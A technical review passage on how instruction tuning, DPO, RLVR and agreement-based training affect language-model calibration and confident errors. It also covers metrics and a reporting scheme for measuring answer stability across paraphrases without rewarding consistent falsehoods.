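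Most of the rise in sycophancy under the five label-producing methods came from one model, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned only to predict text. Its sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average, while sycophancy in the version trained to follow instructions fell by 0.2. The average rise across all five smaller models was only about 4 points, so the other four must have averaged less than half a point. Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning protects against this rise. They still recommend testing for sycophancy after agreement training, partly because developers may apply these methods to a base model before instruction tuning it.

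## What fine-tuning does to calibration

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, usually gives its answers probabilities that match how often they are right. Many experiments have found that this calibration gets worse during *post-training*, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Agreement training is one form of post-training, but few experiments have tested its effect on calibration separately, so these findings don't yet show that rewarding agreement harms calibration.

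The best-known early example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report plots the probability GPT-4 gave each of the four options on a subset of MMLU questions against how often that option was correct. The base model was highly calibrated, but calibration was significantly worse after post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that rewards responses people prefer.

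The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, so the loss of calibration probably didn't come from a loss of knowledge. Post-training made GPT-4 much better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, but worse at estimating its chance of being right. The plot doesn't separate the stages of post-training, so it can't show which of them hurt calibration.

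### Errors at 95% confidence

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and works, and the rest came from TriviaQA. The models answered at temperature zero, and the researchers measured confidence in each answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. A *confident error* is a wrong answer with confidence of at least 0.95.

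| Model | Confident errors: base | Tuned | Calibration error: base | Tuned | Accuracy: base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 0.097 | 0.378 | 52.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 0.042 | 0.400 | 45.9% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 0.018 | 0.262 | 55.3% | 45.6% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 0.017 | 0.264 | 57.7% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 0.066 | 0.371 | 51.0% | 43.4% |

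Fine-tuning made confident errors 10 to 35 times as common. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number of answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 rose from 1,444 to 5,592, and the share of them that were wrong rose from 2.6% to 10.7%. Both increases are about fourfold, so the model made 16 times as many confident errors.

Answers at this level of confidence were right 96 to 97% of the time in the base models, as they should be, but only 74 to 89% of the time in the tuned models. A system that sent every answer below 0.95 to a person for checking would have let through few errors from the base models but many from the tuned ones. Two annotators reviewed 500 of the tuned models' confident errors and judged 98.6% of them real factual errors, so faulty scoring can't explain the increase.

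Asking the models again rarely exposed these errors. The researchers took 1,000 of them from the tuned Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B and drew ten new samples for each at a temperature of 0.7. The same wrong answer recurred 68.4% of the time for Mistral and 72.3% for Qwen, while the right answer appeared no more than 7.1% of the time. Some recurrence is unsurprising because the models had given these answers very high probabilities. At a temperature of 1, recurrence fell to 44.1% for Mistral and 49.5% for Qwen, but the right answer appeared only 12.4% and 10.8% of the time.

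Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in tuned ones. One would expect agreement training to cause this loss of useful variation, but these models had gone through ordinary instruction tuning.

Semantic entropy can still work on tuned models. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.790 for it on chat and instruction-tuned models. Its performance may depend on which errors are included. When Huang and colleagues compared 500 confident errors with 500 equally confident right answers, agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen. A score near 0.5 is hard to avoid in such a comparison, as it is with the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied.

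Other signals did better in that comparison. The entropy of the model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral and 0.732 for Qwen. Probes of the later layers of a heavily tuned Mistral model reached 0.77 to 0.80, about as high as on the base model. Tuning therefore made the answers more uniform but did not remove all the information about which ones were wrong.

### Were the tuned models really less accurate?

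All five tuned models in the table are less accurate than their base versions, by 7.6 to 10.7 points. If these figures are right, tuning made the models' answers to factual questions less truthful and more confident. That would be worse than the 100-question example of majority training, in which calibration worsened but accuracy improved.

Lower accuracy also raises calibration error directly. If a model's confidence stayed the same while its accuracy fell by 9.7 points, its calibration error could rise by about 0.10, a large part of the 0.244 increase for Llama 3.1 8B. But lower accuracy can't explain the rise in Llama's confident errors, which increased 16-fold while its total wrong answers rose by only 22%.

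The fall in accuracy is doubtful, because an appendix to the same paper reports the opposite. There, instruction tuning raises Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 32.1% to 42.8% on PopQA and from 48.6% to 62.1% on TriviaQA, and the other models improve too. The two sets of results can't describe the same test. They may differ in how the models were prompted or how a program matched their answers to the answer key. The human review covered only confident errors, so the program could still have rejected correct but less confident answers.

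Confident errors also increase in the appendix, from 23 to 672 (29-fold) for Llama 3.1 8B and tenfold, rather than 35-fold, for Qwen3 8B. The direction of that result is therefore more believable than its size.

### The chat template

Tuned models normally receive a question inside a *chat template*, a fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. To find out whether the template was causing the overconfidence, Huang and colleagues also gave tuned models the questions as plain text for the model to complete:

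| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Without the template, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the changed weights clearly matter. But removing the template eliminated about half of Mistral's additional confident errors, two thirds of Qwen's and 85% of Llama's, which doesn't fully support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the weights account for most of the overconfidence. The plain-text prompt also lacked the worked examples given to the base models, and this difference could have changed the results in either direction.

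On multiple-choice questions the template seems to matter less. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, made a similar comparison on MMLU with six pairs of models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters. Average calibration error was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models without the template and 0.220 with it. Calibration got worse even though average accuracy improved, from 68.1% for the base models to 71.8% for the tuned models without the template and a further point with it.

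Part of the template's effect may come from marking an answer as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave tuned models a question and an answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were more confident when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's turn, by an average of 16 points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a scale from "very low" to "very high". Presenting the model's answer as the user's improved calibration without retraining.

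### Which stage raises confidence

Post-training usually has several stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce example responses. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) rewards answers that a program verifies as correct.

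The developers of Tülu 3, a family of open models, released a copy after each stage, which allowed Huang and colleagues to follow the change in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Entropy of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

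Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so changes in length can't explain the trend. Length does complicate the results for Zephyr, a tuned version of Mistral 7B. Its confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning and then rose to 655 after DPO. They fell mostly because the model answered in full sentences, whose less predictable words lowered the average probability. With a threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.95, confident errors rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning, from 1,341 to 1,473.

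*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) also found that the stages of fine-tuning affect calibration differently. It measured calibration over the meanings of answers. Nearly all base models, including very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered immediately. For one Mistral model, calibration was significantly worse after DPO and less affected by supervised fine-tuning alone. Base models also became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned before answering, so post-training isn't the only cause of miscalibration.

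Supervised fine-tuning can also repair calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that it restored well-calibrated confidence in Qwen3-4B, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning. Differences in training data may explain the apparent conflict with the Tülu result. The fine-tuning data for Qwen3-4B covered the same kinds of task as the test and included exercises in which the model evaluated its own answers, whereas Tülu's developers used a broad mixture of instructions.

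RLVR increases confident errors even though it rewards correct answers, because it gives no reward for expressing doubt. As in the 100-question example, a model whose preferred answer is usually right scores higher by always giving that answer, so training pushes it to be certain even if its original probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) likewise argues that overconfidence is a structural consequence of rewarding only correct responses. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score. Agreement rewards similarly push models towards certainty, but the answer they favour needn't be correct.

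### Limiting how far preferences push

DPO can keep increasing a model's confidence because its objective has no stopping point. For each pair of responses, let

m = β × [ln(p₁/r₁) − ln(p₂/r₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model in training gives the preferred and rejected responses, r₁ and r₂ are those of the starting model, and β is a constant. This *margin* measures how much training has favoured the preferred response. The loss is

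−ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The loss falls as the margin m grows, at a rate of σ(−m). This rate is 0.5 when m is zero and about 0.02 when m is 3.8, but it never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. If the model has learned nothing about the subject of a pair, training can still widen the margin by increasing the model's confidence.

Huang and colleagues replace m in the loss with the smaller of m and a limit M:

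M = 3.8 × exp(−H / ln|V|)

Here H is the entropy of the starting model's predictions and |V| is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once m passes M, the loss stops changing, so the pair has no further effect on training. The limit M is 3.8 when the starting model is certain and would fall to 1.4 if the model spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. Training therefore stops earlier on pairs where the starting model was unsure.

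They tested this by training Mistral 7B for ten passes through the preference data, starting from a version that made 1,615 confident errors:

| Passes | Confident errors: DPO | With limit | Calibration error: DPO | With limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 0.410 | 0.363 |

The largest reduction in confident errors, 35.3%, came after eight passes. Nearly all of it was an increase that the limit prevented, since the 1,559 errors that remained were only 3% below the starting count. After a single pass, the limit reduced confident errors by 2.4 to 10.8% across four starting models. On Qwen3 8B, ordinary DPO didn't cause runaway growth, and the limit made little difference.

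The limit kept accuracy at 47.6%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 42.9% after ten passes. Calibration error still rose from 0.279 to 0.363, so the limited model also became more overconfident, though more slowly. The method seems useful as a safeguard against training for too long, but it doesn't repair a model that is already overconfident.

Methods that don't change the model's weights did no better. Huang and colleagues tested five, requiring each to keep at least 97% of the correct confident answers. Those that met this requirement removed at most 8.3% of the confident errors. Checking agreement among ten samples removed 6.8%. Telling the model to admit uncertainty removed 5.6% but kept only 65.2% of the correct answers.

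### Stated confidence and the starting point

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) found that the effect of instruction tuning on calibration depends on how researchers measure confidence. The study compared base and tuned versions of three models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on three multiple-choice tests. Token probabilities were less well calibrated after tuning in all nine combinations of model and test. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, their calibration error rose from 0.044 to 0.213, although accuracy barely changed. But when the models stated their confidence, calibration error fell after tuning in six of the nine combinations.

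Tuning raised stated confidence in every case. Whether this improved calibration depended on how the model's confidence compared with its accuracy before tuning. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 82.2% of questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, but stated an average confidence of only 49.2%. Tuning raised its confidence to 90.4% without changing its accuracy, and calibration error fell from 0.330 to 0.085. On MMLU, tuning raised the same model's confidence from 48.2% to 91.8%, but its accuracy rose only from 64.1% to 68.4%. The model went from underconfident to overconfident, and calibration error rose from 0.166 to 0.237.

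The researchers also had each model write five explanations for its answer. After tuning, the explanations for a question shared more of their wording in all nine combinations. On the one test where they checked, this was still true when they compared only explanations of equal length, on questions that the base and tuned models answered the same way. Five explanations from a tuned model may therefore provide less independent evidence than five from a base model. But wording variety and calibration didn't consistently change together, so more uniform text isn't a reliable sign of worse calibration.

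*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) more directly contradicts the claim that post-training harms calibration. It found lower calibration error and higher AUROC after post-training for Qwen3 models of several sizes, with all three confidence measures it used. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models but found the opposite for both token probabilities and stated confidence. The conflict suggests that prompts and test questions can change the result even within one model family.

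Anthropic's system cards for its newest models describe related problems. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions without access to sources, the model declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. These findings show that overconfidence is still a problem in current models, but they don't identify its cause, because neither compares a tuned model with its base version.

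### Direct tests of agreement as a target

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) comes closer to testing agreement itself. It trains a model to state a confidence that matches a chosen target. One target was agreement among ten samples, and the other was an adjusted form of P(True). For Llama 3.2 3B, the results were:

| Target | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
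|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.432 | 0.470 | 0.443 |
| Adjusted P(True) | 0.050 | 0.241 | 0.587 |

The model was worse calibrated after training towards agreement than before any training. Since 56.4% of its answers were correct, stating 100% confidence in every answer would have given a calibration error of 0.436, almost exactly the error the study found. The model had probably learned to state very high confidence regardless of the question.

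The agreement scores were much better calibrated than this, with an error of 0.093 before training. The authors argue that a trained model inherits the calibration of its target. That explains the P(True) result but not such a large deterioration for agreement. The authors say training amplified the target's biases. The experiment trained the model's stated confidence and not its answers, so it doesn't test agreement training as developers normally use it.

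Wilson and colleagues ran a short experiment of this kind, comparing majority-vote rewards with rewards for true answers. The majority vote became more overconfident only with majority-vote rewards, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of rewarding agreement than any comparison of base and tuned models.

### Guard models that became better calibrated

The strongest contrary result comes from *guard models*, which estimate whether another model's response is safe. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) found that harmless rewording could greatly change these estimates. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41.

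They trained six guard models to give every paraphrase of a response the same score, without using any safety labels. If the n paraphrases have scores pᵢ and the target is t, the loss is

(1/n) Σ |pᵢ − t|

The target t depends on how the scores are distributed. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, t is a low value, such as the 25th percentile. If a few score much lower, t is a high value, such as the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, t is at about the 40th percentile. Pinneri and Louizos call this target *skew-aware*, and also tried the mean and the median.

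On a separate set of responses that people had labelled as safe or unsafe, calibration error changed as follows:

| Guard model | Before training | Mean target | Skew-aware target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 0.283 | 0.262 | 0.185 |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 0.256 | 0.229 | 0.183 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.137 | 0.089 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.101 | 0.127 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.483 | 0.444 | 0.423 |
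| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.483 | 0.464 | 0.444 |
| Average | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.242 |

Pinneri and Louizos describe the improvement as up to 40%, though the largest in these results is 35%. Accuracy rose for five of the six models, and rewording changed the models' safe-or-unsafe verdicts much less often. Agreement training can therefore improve stability, accuracy and calibration together, even without labels.

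This is partly because a guard model answers with a single score between 0 and 1, and its target is always within the range of scores it already gives. A majority-vote target would have pushed every score towards 0 or 1. The guard models instead learned distribution-level invariance, which doesn't require certainty.

Combining scores can also improve them, because squared error is convex, but this can't be the main explanation here. The mean target simply averages the scores, and it left average calibration error unchanged and lowered accuracy. Pinneri and Louizos noticed that this target tended to push scores upwards, so a model became more stable partly by rating more responses as safe. The skew-aware target leans towards caution when the scores are symmetric or a few are unusually high. In effect, it adds an assumption about which mistakes are likely, and that assumption seems to have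 suited these models and this test.

Most of the improvement probably came from correcting existing overconfidence. The four models that improved had calibration errors above 0.25 before training, while the two Granite Guardian models started below 0.09 and got worse.

*Temperature scaling* also supports this. It divides the log-odds of every score by a number T, which a tester chooses using labelled examples. If the best T is above 1, the scores were too extreme, and if it is below 1, they weren't extreme enough. For LLaMA Guard 8B, the best T was 5.0 before agreement training and 3.2 afterwards, so the training had removed some of its overconfidence. For Granite Guardian 8B, it fell from 0.96 to 0.57, which means that the model's scores were about right before training and too cautious afterwards.

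The results for guard models and instruction-tuned language models therefore don't really conflict. Instruction tuning usually made confidence more extreme, which harmed models that were well calibrated and helped some that had been too cautious. The guard training usually made scores less extreme, with the opposite effects. Pinneri and Louizos got the best calibration in five of their six models by following agreement training with temperature scaling, which needs labelled examples.

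## Measuring stability without rewarding uniform falsehood

A developer who measures only stability can't tell whether agreement training has improved a model, as it did most of the guard models, or has fixed its errors in place. Suppose three imaginary models each answer 100 questions in ten wordings:

- The *always-wrong* model repeats one wrong answer to each question under every wording.
- The *all-or-nothing* model is right under every wording of 70 questions. On each of the other 30, it repeats one wrong answer.
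- The *divided* model is also right under every wording of 70 questions. On each of the other 30, it gives the right answer under five wordings and one wrong answer under the other five. Under any single wording, it gets 15 of these 30 right.

With vote share as the measure of confidence, they score as follows:

| | Always wrong | All-or-nothing | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
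| Accuracy | 0% | 70% | 85% |
| Brier score | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Spread of accuracy across wordings | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The divided model ranks last on agreement, although it is the most accurate and the only one whose varying answers would help a user find its errors.

The spread is zero for all three because each model gets the same number of questions right under every wording. The divided model gets 85 right each time, but which 85 changes with the wording. GPT-4.1 showed a similar pattern in the study by Faghih and colleagues, where its gains and losses under rewording nearly cancelled out.

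Accuracy ranks the three models sensibly but doesn't distinguish repeated errors from occasional ones. A model that was always right on 85 questions and repeated a wrong answer on each of the other 15 would also score 85%, but rewording the questions wouldn't expose any of its errors. Its Brier score would be 0.15, which is worse than the divided model's. But a model that was always right on 40 questions and divided on 60 would have the same Brier score, and rewording would expose all of its errors.

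### Agreement corrected for chance

Fleiss' kappa, which Zhou and colleagues used to decide when to stop training, corrects agreement for chance. It can detect a model that gives the same answer to every question, but not one that repeats a different false answer for each question, so the always-wrong model can have a kappa of 1.

A model can have a low kappa even when its answers are accurate and consistent. Suppose the right answer to every question on a yes-or-no test is "yes". A model answers "yes" 990 times out of 1,000, and its ten "no" answers fall on ten different questions. It is 99% accurate, and its repeated answers to the same question agree 98% of the time. But chance would produce the same agreement, so kappa is about zero. A tester should therefore use a test on which the right answers are reasonably balanced between "yes" and "no".

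On open questions, kappa adds little to raw agreement. If 100 questions have 100 different answers, the agreement expected by chance is only 0.01.

### Spread of accuracy

Many studies report how much a model's overall score varies between wordings. Hejabi and colleagues, for example, report the standard deviation of F1 across prompt formats, which their training reduced by 3.29 points on average. This kind of spread is zero for all three imaginary models.

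Choi avoids part of the problem by calculating the spread for each question before averaging. The model answers each of RoParQ's three wordings with the options in eight orders, which gives each wording its own accuracy. The metric, XParaCon, is

XParaCon = −log₂[(1/n) Σ SD]

where SD is the standard deviation of the three accuracies for one question and n is the number of questions. A higher score means more stability, and an increase of 1 means that the average standard deviation has halved.

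XParaCon does detect the divided model's instability when applied to ten wordings. The standard deviation is 0.5 on 30 questions and zero on the rest, which averages to 0.15 and gives a score of 2.74. But the always-wrong and all-or-nothing models have a standard deviation of zero on every question, so their scores are infinite.

In Choi's results, Mistral-7B scored 2.73 on XParaCon for mathematics and Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.92, so Mistral looks much more stable. But Mistral was right only 34.4% of the time, against 73.8% for Llama. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Llama because Choi selected questions on which Llama was inconsistent. Even so, someone choosing between them by XParaCon alone would pick the less accurate model.

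### POSIX

A spread of accuracies also doesn't distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that gives a new wrong answer each time. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, criticise earlier measures for this and propose a sensitivity index based on probabilities. For one question in N wordings, it is

ψ = 1/[N(N − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |ln[P(yⱼ given xᵢ) / P(yⱼ given xⱼ)]|

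Here yⱼ is the model's answer to wording xⱼ, and Lⱼ is the number of tokens in that answer. Each term measures how much the probability of the answer to one wording changes when the model is given another wording. POSIX is the average of ψ over all questions, and lower values mean less sensitivity.

Suppose a model answers Canberra under two wordings of a question, with probability 0.9 under one and 0.6 under the other. Its answers agree, but ψ is ln(0.9/0.6), or 0.41. If Canberra had probability 0.6 and Sydney 0.4 under both wordings, ψ would be zero even if the model sampled different cities. POSIX therefore measures how much a model's answer probabilities change between wordings, and a model can do well on it without becoming more certain.

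But by design, POSIX doesn't measure whether answers are correct, so a model that gives Sydney the same probability under every wording scores a perfect zero. POSIX can also overstate instability, because changing "Canberra" to "It's Canberra" can change the probabilities a lot without changing the meaning.

The calculation needs the probability of each answer under every other wording, which many commercial services don't provide. It also takes a lot of computation. Chatterjee and colleagues compared 21 versions of each question, which takes 420 comparisons per question.

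The result depends heavily on what the tester varies. For Llama 2 7B on MMLU, POSIX was 0.16 when the researchers paraphrased the question and 1.12 when they changed the layout of the prompt. Adding one worked example to the prompt lowered these scores to 0.035 and 0.51. Two models' scores are comparable only if the testers used the same variations and the same number of examples.

### Separating wording from difficulty

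Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, ask how much of the variation in a model's correctness comes from wording and how much comes from some problems being harder than others. Let θ be the model's accuracy across the wordings of one problem. The total variance in correctness is then

Var(correct) = average of θ(1 − θ) + Var(θ)

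The average of θ(1 − θ) is the variance due to wording, and Var(θ) is the variance between problems. The researchers also define *paraphrastic consistency*, the probability that two answers to differently worded versions of a problem are both right or both wrong:

consistency = 1 − 2 × average of θ(1 − θ)

For the divided model, θ is 1 on 70 questions and 0.5 on 30. The variance due to wording is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, and the total variance is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Wording therefore accounts for 59% of the variance. The remaining 41% is the model's reliability as test theory defines it, with questions in the role of test-takers.

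| Measure | Always wrong | All-or-nothing | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa, on balanced yes-or-no questions | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| XParaCon | Infinite | Infinite | 2.74 |
| Paraphrastic consistency | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Share of variance due to wording | Undefined | 0% | 59% |

Each of the four measures either scores the all-or-nothing model above the divided one or can't distinguish it from the always-wrong one. The variance decomposition is still the most useful for diagnosis. When wording accounts for a high share of a model's variance, the model often has the knowledge to answer but doesn't always use it. When the share is low, the remaining errors come from the problems themselves, and more agreement training is unlikely to help.

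Paraphrastic consistency should also be read alongside accuracy, because a model's accuracy determines the lowest consistency it can have. At an accuracy of A, the minimum is 1 − 2A(1 − A), which is 0.68 for a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.98 for one that is right 99% of the time. Srikanth and colleagues found that their most accurate model, a version of RoBERTa, had a consistency of only about 0.9, so about one in ten pairs of wordings produced one right answer and one wrong one.

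If a model samples its answers at random, the tester should also repeat each wording and subtract the variance that appears between repeats.

### A scheme for reporting results

No single number can show stability, accuracy and honest doubt at once, so a tester should report several. A count of three outcomes already separates the imaginary models:

| Outcome | Always wrong | All-or-nothing | Divided |
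|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer under every wording | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Same wrong answer under every wording | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Answers differ | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Most published results leave out the middle row. Faghih and colleagues report the share of questions a model gets right under every wording and the share it gets right under at least one. Both would be 70% for the all-or-nothing model, and they would be 70% and 100% for the divided model. They call the difference the "reliability gap", and by that measure the all-or-nothing model looks better. The gap is the same whether that model responds to the questions it never gets right with one repeated falsehood, ten different ones or a refusal to answer. Answering "I don't know" under every wording should have its own row, since it is stable but asserts nothing false.

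Adding noise to a model's answers could shrink the middle row. If the always-wrong model gave a random answer 10% of the time, only about 35 of its 100 errors would still be unanimous. Counting at least nine matching answers out of ten as a repeated error would catch about 74 of the 100.

**Accuracy under the worst wording** is the share of questions that a model gets right however the user phrases them. It gives no credit for repeating a falsehood, but it depends on how many wordings the tester tries. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right under each wording would answer all ten wordings correctly 60% of the time, and all twenty 36% of the time. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) proposes a less strict version, which counts a question as correct if at least a chosen share of the repeated answers are right. If nine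 correct answers out of ten are enough, the same model passes 91% of the time.

The result also depends on how hard the tester looks for a wording that makes the model fail. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to write paraphrases that expose errors. It rewards a paraphrase only if it keeps the question's meaning and draws an answer that conflicts with the known one, with larger rewards for more serious conflicts. This should find weaknesses that ordinary paraphrases miss. It may also exploit flaws in the check on meaning, because subtly changing the question is an easy way to produce a "wrong" answer. A developer could also make a model look more stable than it is by choosing ten nearly identical wordings.

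A proper scoring rule penalises confident errors more than doubtful ones. Ding applied one such rule, the Brier score, to vote shares on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4.1, the most self-consistent model in the study, scored 0.42, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.26 when it reasoned step by step. Lower is better, so both models' vote shares did worse than an uninformative claim of 50% confidence in every answer, which would have scored 0.25.

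The Brier score in the opening table has a loophole, because it considers only the answer the model gave. A model that gave ten different wrong answers to each question would have a vote share of 10% for each of them and an excellent score of 0.01. The tester can close the loophole by scoring the whole distribution of answers:

score = Σ (vote share − z)²

The sum runs over every possible answer, including the right one even if the model never gave it, and z is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others.

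| What the tester scores | Always wrong | All-or-nothing | Divided | Ten different wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer given | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.01 |
| The whole distribution | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.10 |

This score doesn't reward a model for giving more consistent answers than the evidence supports. If the evidence supports Canberra at 60% and Sydney at 40%, answering in those proportions has an expected score of 0.48, while always answering Canberra has a worse expected score of 0.80. But a model that always answered Canberra and stated 60% confidence would be equally honest, and its stable answer might be more useful. The tester should therefore score stated confidence separately, and must report accuracy alongside it, because a model that gave an absurd answer to every question and stated 0% confidence would get a perfect Brier score.

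**Error against coverage** measures how often the model, or a system built around it, is wrong when it answers only the questions it is confident about. The tester ranks the questions by confidence and calculates the error rate among those at the top of the list. *Coverage* is the share of questions answered.

| Coverage | Always wrong | All-or-nothing | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% errors | 30% errors | 0% errors |
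| 100% | 100% errors | 30% errors | 15% errors |

The divided model can avoid every error by declining the questions on which its answers conflict. This doesn't work for the all-or-nothing model, because its vote share is the same on every question. In Ding's results, accepting only answers with a vote share of at least 80% left GPT-4.1 mini with 59% coverage and 28% errors when it reasoned step by step. The same rule left GPT-4.1 with 77% coverage but 48% errors, on a slightly different set of questions.

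Reporting coverage, the share of questions a model attempts, also prevents it from looking good by refusing to answer or by guessing. When Faghih and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each question before answering, it answered 12.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly, up from 9.2%. But its coverage rose from 49% to 81%, and its error rate on attempted questions rose from 81% to 85%.

### Contrast questions

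Paraphrases test whether a model keeps its answer when it should, so a model can do well on them by ignoring details. *Contrast questions*, which look alike but have different answers, test whether it also changes its answer when it should. For example, "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What is the largest city in Australia?" share most of their words, but the answers are Canberra and Sydney. A model that answers "Sydney" to any question about Australian cities would be perfectly stable across paraphrases of either question but would get the capital wrong.

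Srikanth and colleagues cite Gardner and colleagues (2020), who made small edits to test questions that changed the correct label. One of the paraphrases that Srikanth and colleagues rejected shows how small such an edit can be. The task is to decide whether a new fact strengthens or weakens the claim that it is okay to cancel a job interview. The original fact is that the person is too lazy to get out of bed. A worker paraphrased this by saying that the person felt sick and couldn't get up, which makes cancelling seem much more reasonable. Training a model to treat these sentences alike would make it worse at the task.

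The simplest way to score contrast questions is to give credit only when the model gets both members of a pair right. On a balanced set of true and false claims, a model that says "true" to everything gets half of the claims right but none of the pairs. Random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right on average. A tester can also word each member in several ways and require the right answer every time, so that a model gets no credit if its answer changes with the wording or is the same for both members.

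The contrasts have to vary in form. If every pair differed by the word "not", a model could learn to reverse its answer whenever that word appeared, so some pairs should differ in a name, a date or a unit. Some paraphrases should also change as many words as the contrasts do while keeping the same answer. Otherwise a model could use the amount of rewording to guess whether to change its answer.

### Valid paraphrases and equivalent answers

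The parts of the scheme need different materials:

| Part | Known answers | Valid paraphrases | Judge of equivalent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of outcomes | Yes | Yes | To grade answers and to group them |
| Accuracy under the worst wording | Yes | Yes | To grade answers |
| Brier score | Yes | For vote shares | To grade answers and to group them |
| Error against coverage | Yes | For vote shares | To grade answers |
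| Contrast questions | Yes | Only with several wordings | To grade answers |

Faulty paraphrases matter most for accuracy under the worst wording, because a single faulty paraphrase is enough to make the model fail a question. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write the paraphrases and then check that each asked for the same information as the original. A smaller model also checked that the original and the paraphrase entailed each other. When people reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs that passed, agreement that the two questions asked the same thing was 92 to 98%, depending on the dataset.

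Even a small share of faulty paraphrases can affect many questions. If 2% of paraphrases change the meaning and each question has nine of them, about 17% of questions will have at least one bad wording. If 8% do, about 53% of questions will. Not every change in meaning changes the answer, and the researchers report that a stricter check with several judges left their conclusions unchanged. A tester who reports worst-wording accuracy should still have a person read the wordings that caused the failures.

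Strict automatic checks favour simple rewording. Srikanth and colleagues considered using an entailment model to approve paraphrases but found it too strict. They instead paid people to write 7,782 paraphrases of 1,000 problems, and one of the researchers checked every paraphrase. Four checkers judged which paraphrases in a sample of 100 were valid, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.81. In three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human ones, probably because the human ones differed more from the originals. A test that uses only machine-written paraphrases is therefore likely to overstate stability.

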